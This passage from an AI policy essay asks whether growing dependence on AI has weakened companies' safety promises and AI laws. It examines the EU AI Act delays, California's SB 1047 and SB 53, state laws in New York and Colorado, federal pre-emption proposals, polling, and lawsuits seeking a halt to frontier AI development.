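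The state attorneys general made more difference. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was the only potentially expensive promise that survived even in part, and OpenAI had planned to end it until they objected. They had the same powers over the cap on investors' profits, but they let OpenAI remove it in exchange for giving the nonprofit shares. That is defensible, because a charity can sell an asset for a fair price, but the power to stop a dangerous release is hard to price.

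Cost seems to matter at least as much as enforcement, because Google kept its 1 percent promise without anyone forcing it to. That promise also gave rivals no reason to expect Google to fall behind. The companies cited competition when they changed the other three promises, as we would expect from Bova and colleagues' model, in which a clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. But competition is also a convenient excuse, and it grew at the same time as the companies' revenue, so we cannot separate the effects of competition and revenue in these cases.

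### Restraint after the revenue came

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

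The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason the figure is so low is that smaller-scale research was continuing, by Amodei's account. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. That pause could cost Anthropic more in lost sales. But Anthropic set the terms of both measures itself, so it can presumably end them when it chooses.

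On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of model capability and is easy to game. Companies that cannot agree on a measurement will find it hard to agree on a limit, and the proposal does not restrict OpenAI until they do.

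In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter as its principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not. Keeping the promise could mean handing the lead to a rival like Anthropic. That would cost OpenAI's shareholders a lot of money, and OpenAI had no shareholders when it made the promise.

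## AI laws made before and after mass adoption

A company can usually drop its own promise, but only legislators or judges can release it from a law. Legislators drafted the first general AI laws when few people used AI, and revised several of them as its use grew fast. If AI is harder to restrict once people depend on it, we would expect most of the revisions to have loosened the rules, and the pressure to loosen them to have come from the makers and users of AI.

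### Dependence in late 2026

Anthropic's stock-market offering is one measure of how much money now depends on AI. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. At that valuation, the shares sold were only about 5 percent of the company, so founders, employees and earlier investors still owned nearly all of it. Ownership will probably spread, because funds that track the stock market buy shares in large companies once those companies join an index.

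Far more people own shares in the older technology companies that make or supply AI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. That is about $19,000 per American household, though foreigners own some of the shares and the richest tenth of households own most of the rest. Smith attributes the fall to the election result. If investors sold because they feared stricter rules, by Tullock's reasoning the fall also made those rules a little easier to pass.

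More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT alone had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many AI users would struggle without it.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 8 percent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025. Among large companies, 55 percent used it in 2025. These surveys count a company even if it uses only one tool in one department, so the share that would struggle to work without AI is probably smaller.

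Governments also use AI more each year. GAO found 571 uses at eleven American federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A judge suspended the order the following month. Six months is a short time to replace software that a military relies on, and the deadline was plausible only because rival companies sold similar models. The government seems to depend on AI much more than on any one supplier.

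The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections, as Olson's theory predicts. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Meta set up funds of its own. But the industry is not united, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

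### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. "High-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets credit, would require risk assessments, record-keeping and human oversight. Most other uses would carry few or no duties.

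ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, records that Parliament and the member governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for these models with a voluntary code, partly to protect two young European companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Neither company had much revenue yet, so the three governments were defending money that the companies hoped to earn. Opposition of this kind can therefore begin well before people depend on a technology. The Act still came into force in August 2024 with binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

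Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both sets in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set would have applied.

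The regulation also relaxed some requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. AI in machinery moved to a separate machinery law, and some concessions for small companies now extend to medium-sized ones. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time. That seems fair, because the regulation has so far delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months without making them much less strict.

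Other parts of the law stayed on schedule or became stricter. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to produce such material and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

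The European Union gave the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason for banning them. The restriction came late, when the apps already had users and presumably revenue, but it passed within months. Hardly anyone would defend the apps in public.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The official reason is that the technical standards were not ready. A harmonised standard explains in detail how to meet a legal duty, and regulators presume that a company following it complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set of these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published one standard, on how AI providers should manage quality. Many governments were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

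This explains the delay, but not all of its details. The Commission's first version would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law made those dates fixed, which gave companies certainty and lets them keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early.

The drafting was partly at fault. The Omnibus acknowledges that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was unclear and could have covered AI that was never meant to count as high-risk. The new definition excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

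Competition between states is the main rival explanation. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* reports that political commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to be more lenient with large American AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use the idea of an AI race to argue against safety rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, for example, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri argues that a lead gained this way would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Even if Abiri is right, governments may still act out of fear of falling behind.

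There is also some evidence that dependence contributed to the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause. Most of these companies use AI rather than sell it. But the EU postponed the duties for recruitment and credit software, while the duties for general-purpose models, whose makers have by far the most users and revenue, took effect on time. If dependence had been the main cause, we would expect the opposite. However, the general-purpose duties are cheaper to meet, and a code of practice for them was ready.

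Unfinished standards therefore look like the main reason for the delay, and competition seems to have made the Commission more willing to grant it. A change of government probably mattered less. The Parliament elected in June 2024 was further to the right than the one that passed the Act, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission before and after the election.

### Systems already on the market

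The Act also exempts many older systems. The high-risk duties will apply to a system launched before the start date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Under the Omnibus, the exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that has sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical ones with no extra checks. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of age, and the outright bans apply to older systems too.

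If one company launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028, the first company can sell its program for years without meeting the high-risk duties, while the rival has to meet them from the start. By postponing the date, the EU gave companies 16 more months to launch products like this under the exemption.

American power companies spent decades arguing about what counted as a major modification of an old plant, and AI companies will have the same reason to argue about what counts as a significant change. Most AI companies update their products far more often than power companies rebuild boilers, so many exemptions should end fairly soon. But some companies may delay a safer version to stay exempt.

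The EU gave companies less time to comply with its labeling rule. Generative AI systems must mark their output as artificial, and systems already on the market in August 2026 got four months to comply. Those systems have many more users than any recruitment program. The cost of complying explains the difference better than the number of users does, since a company can add a mark without redesigning its product.

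### Two California bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and pay for yearly outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

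A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. It has been in force since January 2026.

Both bills had the same sponsor and went to the same governor, so a change of government does not explain the different outcomes. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between the two decisions. As people came to depend more on AI, it became easier to pass a law, but only a much weaker one.

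Dependence may explain why SB 53 is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he also objected that the bill considered only a model's size and cost, when a small model used for something critical could be just as dangerous. After the veto, he set up an expert group that recommended disclosure and incident reporting, roughly what SB 53 requires. This suggests his doubts about the vetoed bill's design were real, although experts chosen by a governor who had just vetoed a strict bill were unlikely to recommend another one.

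SB 53 was also easier to pass because the leading developers had already promised to follow published safety policies, so it required little new of them. But it lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which no outsider could do when Anthropic and Google changed their promises. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

### New York and Colorado

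New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The final version doesn't include the ban, and its maximum fine is $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

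Industry pressure is an obvious explanation, since Leading the Future had already named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in a congressional race. But matching California's law also had practical benefits. Companies can comply with two similar state laws more cheaply than with two different ones, and a matching law was easier to defend because President Trump had signed an order against state AI rules days earlier.

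Colorado acted earlier than either state. In May 2024 it passed the first broad American law on discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops most of the risk assessments and mainly gives people notice, an explanation and a chance to have a person review the decision.

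Poor drafting probably explains more of this than dependence on AI does. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's law on the day he signed it and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. By 2025 the state's attorney general and the mayor of Denver also wanted a delay. Colorado has no AI company as large as California's, so there was less revenue to protect, but many of its employers and public bodies had started to use AI and would have had to carry out the assessments the law required. The long gap between passing the law and applying it gave them time to object. Passing a law early does less to protect it if legislators delay the date it takes effect.

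### Attempts to override the states

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, note that American states had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Most of these laws are narrow, and the count doesn't measure how strict they are. *Regulating AI* also reviews the reports of 18 state committees on AI and finds that they described the benefits more fully than the risks, so state legislators have been regulating a technology that they mostly hope will spread.

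AI companies would generally prefer one national law, and Congress can provide it by overriding state laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years and offered almost nothing in its place. The Senate removed the measure on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Leicht warns in *A Moving Target* that the fight was much closer than this vote suggests. In December President Trump issued an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funds.

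The 2026 drafts offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By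 early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

Over 16 months, proposals to pre-empt state AI laws went from offering almost nothing in return to offering a federal power that SB 1047 would not have given California. AI companies may accept this trade, as the chemical industry did in 2016. But the proposals are only drafts, and party politics explains part of the trend, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. Smith expects the new Congress to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but not to end the patchwork of state laws. If Congress passes a strict law in 2027, the political change will explain it at least as well as the growth in AI use.

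### Did the early rules miss their target?

Leicht argues that legislators keep designing rules around current AI systems, only for the technology to change. The AI Act initially focused on systems built for one purpose, just before general-purpose models took over. Legislators then added thresholds based on the computing power used in training, just before developers began to get better results by letting models think for longer after training. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same problem.

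A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that works on each problem for hours may well be more capable than one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations that answers at once, but only the second is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047 did, so waiting a year for the narrower law did not solve this problem. The AI Act's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, and the Commission can change it without a new law.

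One reply is that legislators should have written general duties, such as a duty to take reasonable care, that do not depend on how a model works. For example, when Italy's data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, it relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was adopted in 2016 and was not written with chatbots in mind.

General wording in a law can move hard decisions from legislators to a technical committee without making them any easier, as happened with the EU's AI Act. Many of the Act's high-risk duties are general, such as the requirements that a system be suitably accurate and that people be able to oversee it. Companies therefore needed standards to know how to comply, and when the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties.

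Leicht supports rules that don't depend on a particular AI paradigm, such as reporting requirements, outside testing and whistleblower protection, but doubts that they are enough. Even liability, which looks general, works less well for AI agents that act on their own than for ordinary products, because it is harder to say who was responsible for what an agent did. Leicht also doubts that rules that take effect only when a trigger is met would work, partly because politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing yet.

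For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on how well authorities apply and enforce them than on their scope or technical detail. This suggests that enforcement may matter more than the wording discussed above. Only two or three of the experts came from industry, and a panel's opinion is weak evidence about the future. But their view fits what happened under the American chemical law, where a shortage of staff held back the EPA even after Congress had improved the wording.

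In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reply instead that it is normal for regulators to focus on the wrong problems at first. Early railway regulators worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think legislators should expect such mistakes and keep correcting them, though they admit that rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them. The Omnibus is a mixed example, because the EU used what it had learned to ban a new abuse and fix a bad definition, but postponed the high-risk duties before anyone could see how they worked.

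### Public opinion and use

If people grew attached to AI as they used it, support for restricting it should have fallen, as support for a TikTok ban did. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults about AI for several years:

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Have ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
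| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when fewer than one in five adults had tried it. Concern then hardly changed while use almost doubled. Experience with chatbots does not seem to have reassured people much or made them more worried.

Polls on support for AI rules are harder to compare than polls on concern about AI. In 2023 Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they were more worried that the government would regulate it too little or too much, and 67 percent said too little. In 2024 Pew asked all adults about AI in general and added a "not sure" option, and 58 percent said too little, while 21 percent said too much. The new wording may explain the entire drop. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

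These answers were easy to give because nobody in the surveys had to give up a product. They are better evidence about rules for developers, which users would hardly notice, than about limits on what a chatbot may do. Still, the evidence from 2026 is consistent with the surveys. By that summer most Americans in one poll favoured taking half of the AI companies' stock, and in November voters chose the restrictive side on every local question about data centres.

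### Calls for a halt

Some groups now want much more than disclosure. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (*Claims Journal*, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

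Nobody could have brought this case in 2019, when OpenAI had no products to sell. The companies' growth led to the business practices the nonprofits are complaining about, but it also gave the companies an argument against a halt. An American judge asked to stop an activity normally considers how stopping it would harm the defendant and the public. With a billion users and trillions of dollars of shares at stake, that harm would be very large, so dependence could weigh against the nonprofits even if the judge agreed with them about the danger. The suit is a sign of organised demand for a halt, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can impose one.

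Eleven days later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments had needed 13 years just to agree to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Guterres made the call five weeks before the end of his term, so someone else will have to pursue it. By then AI models had become far more capable as well as more widely used, and people may want restrictions because of what AI can now do, however many people use it.
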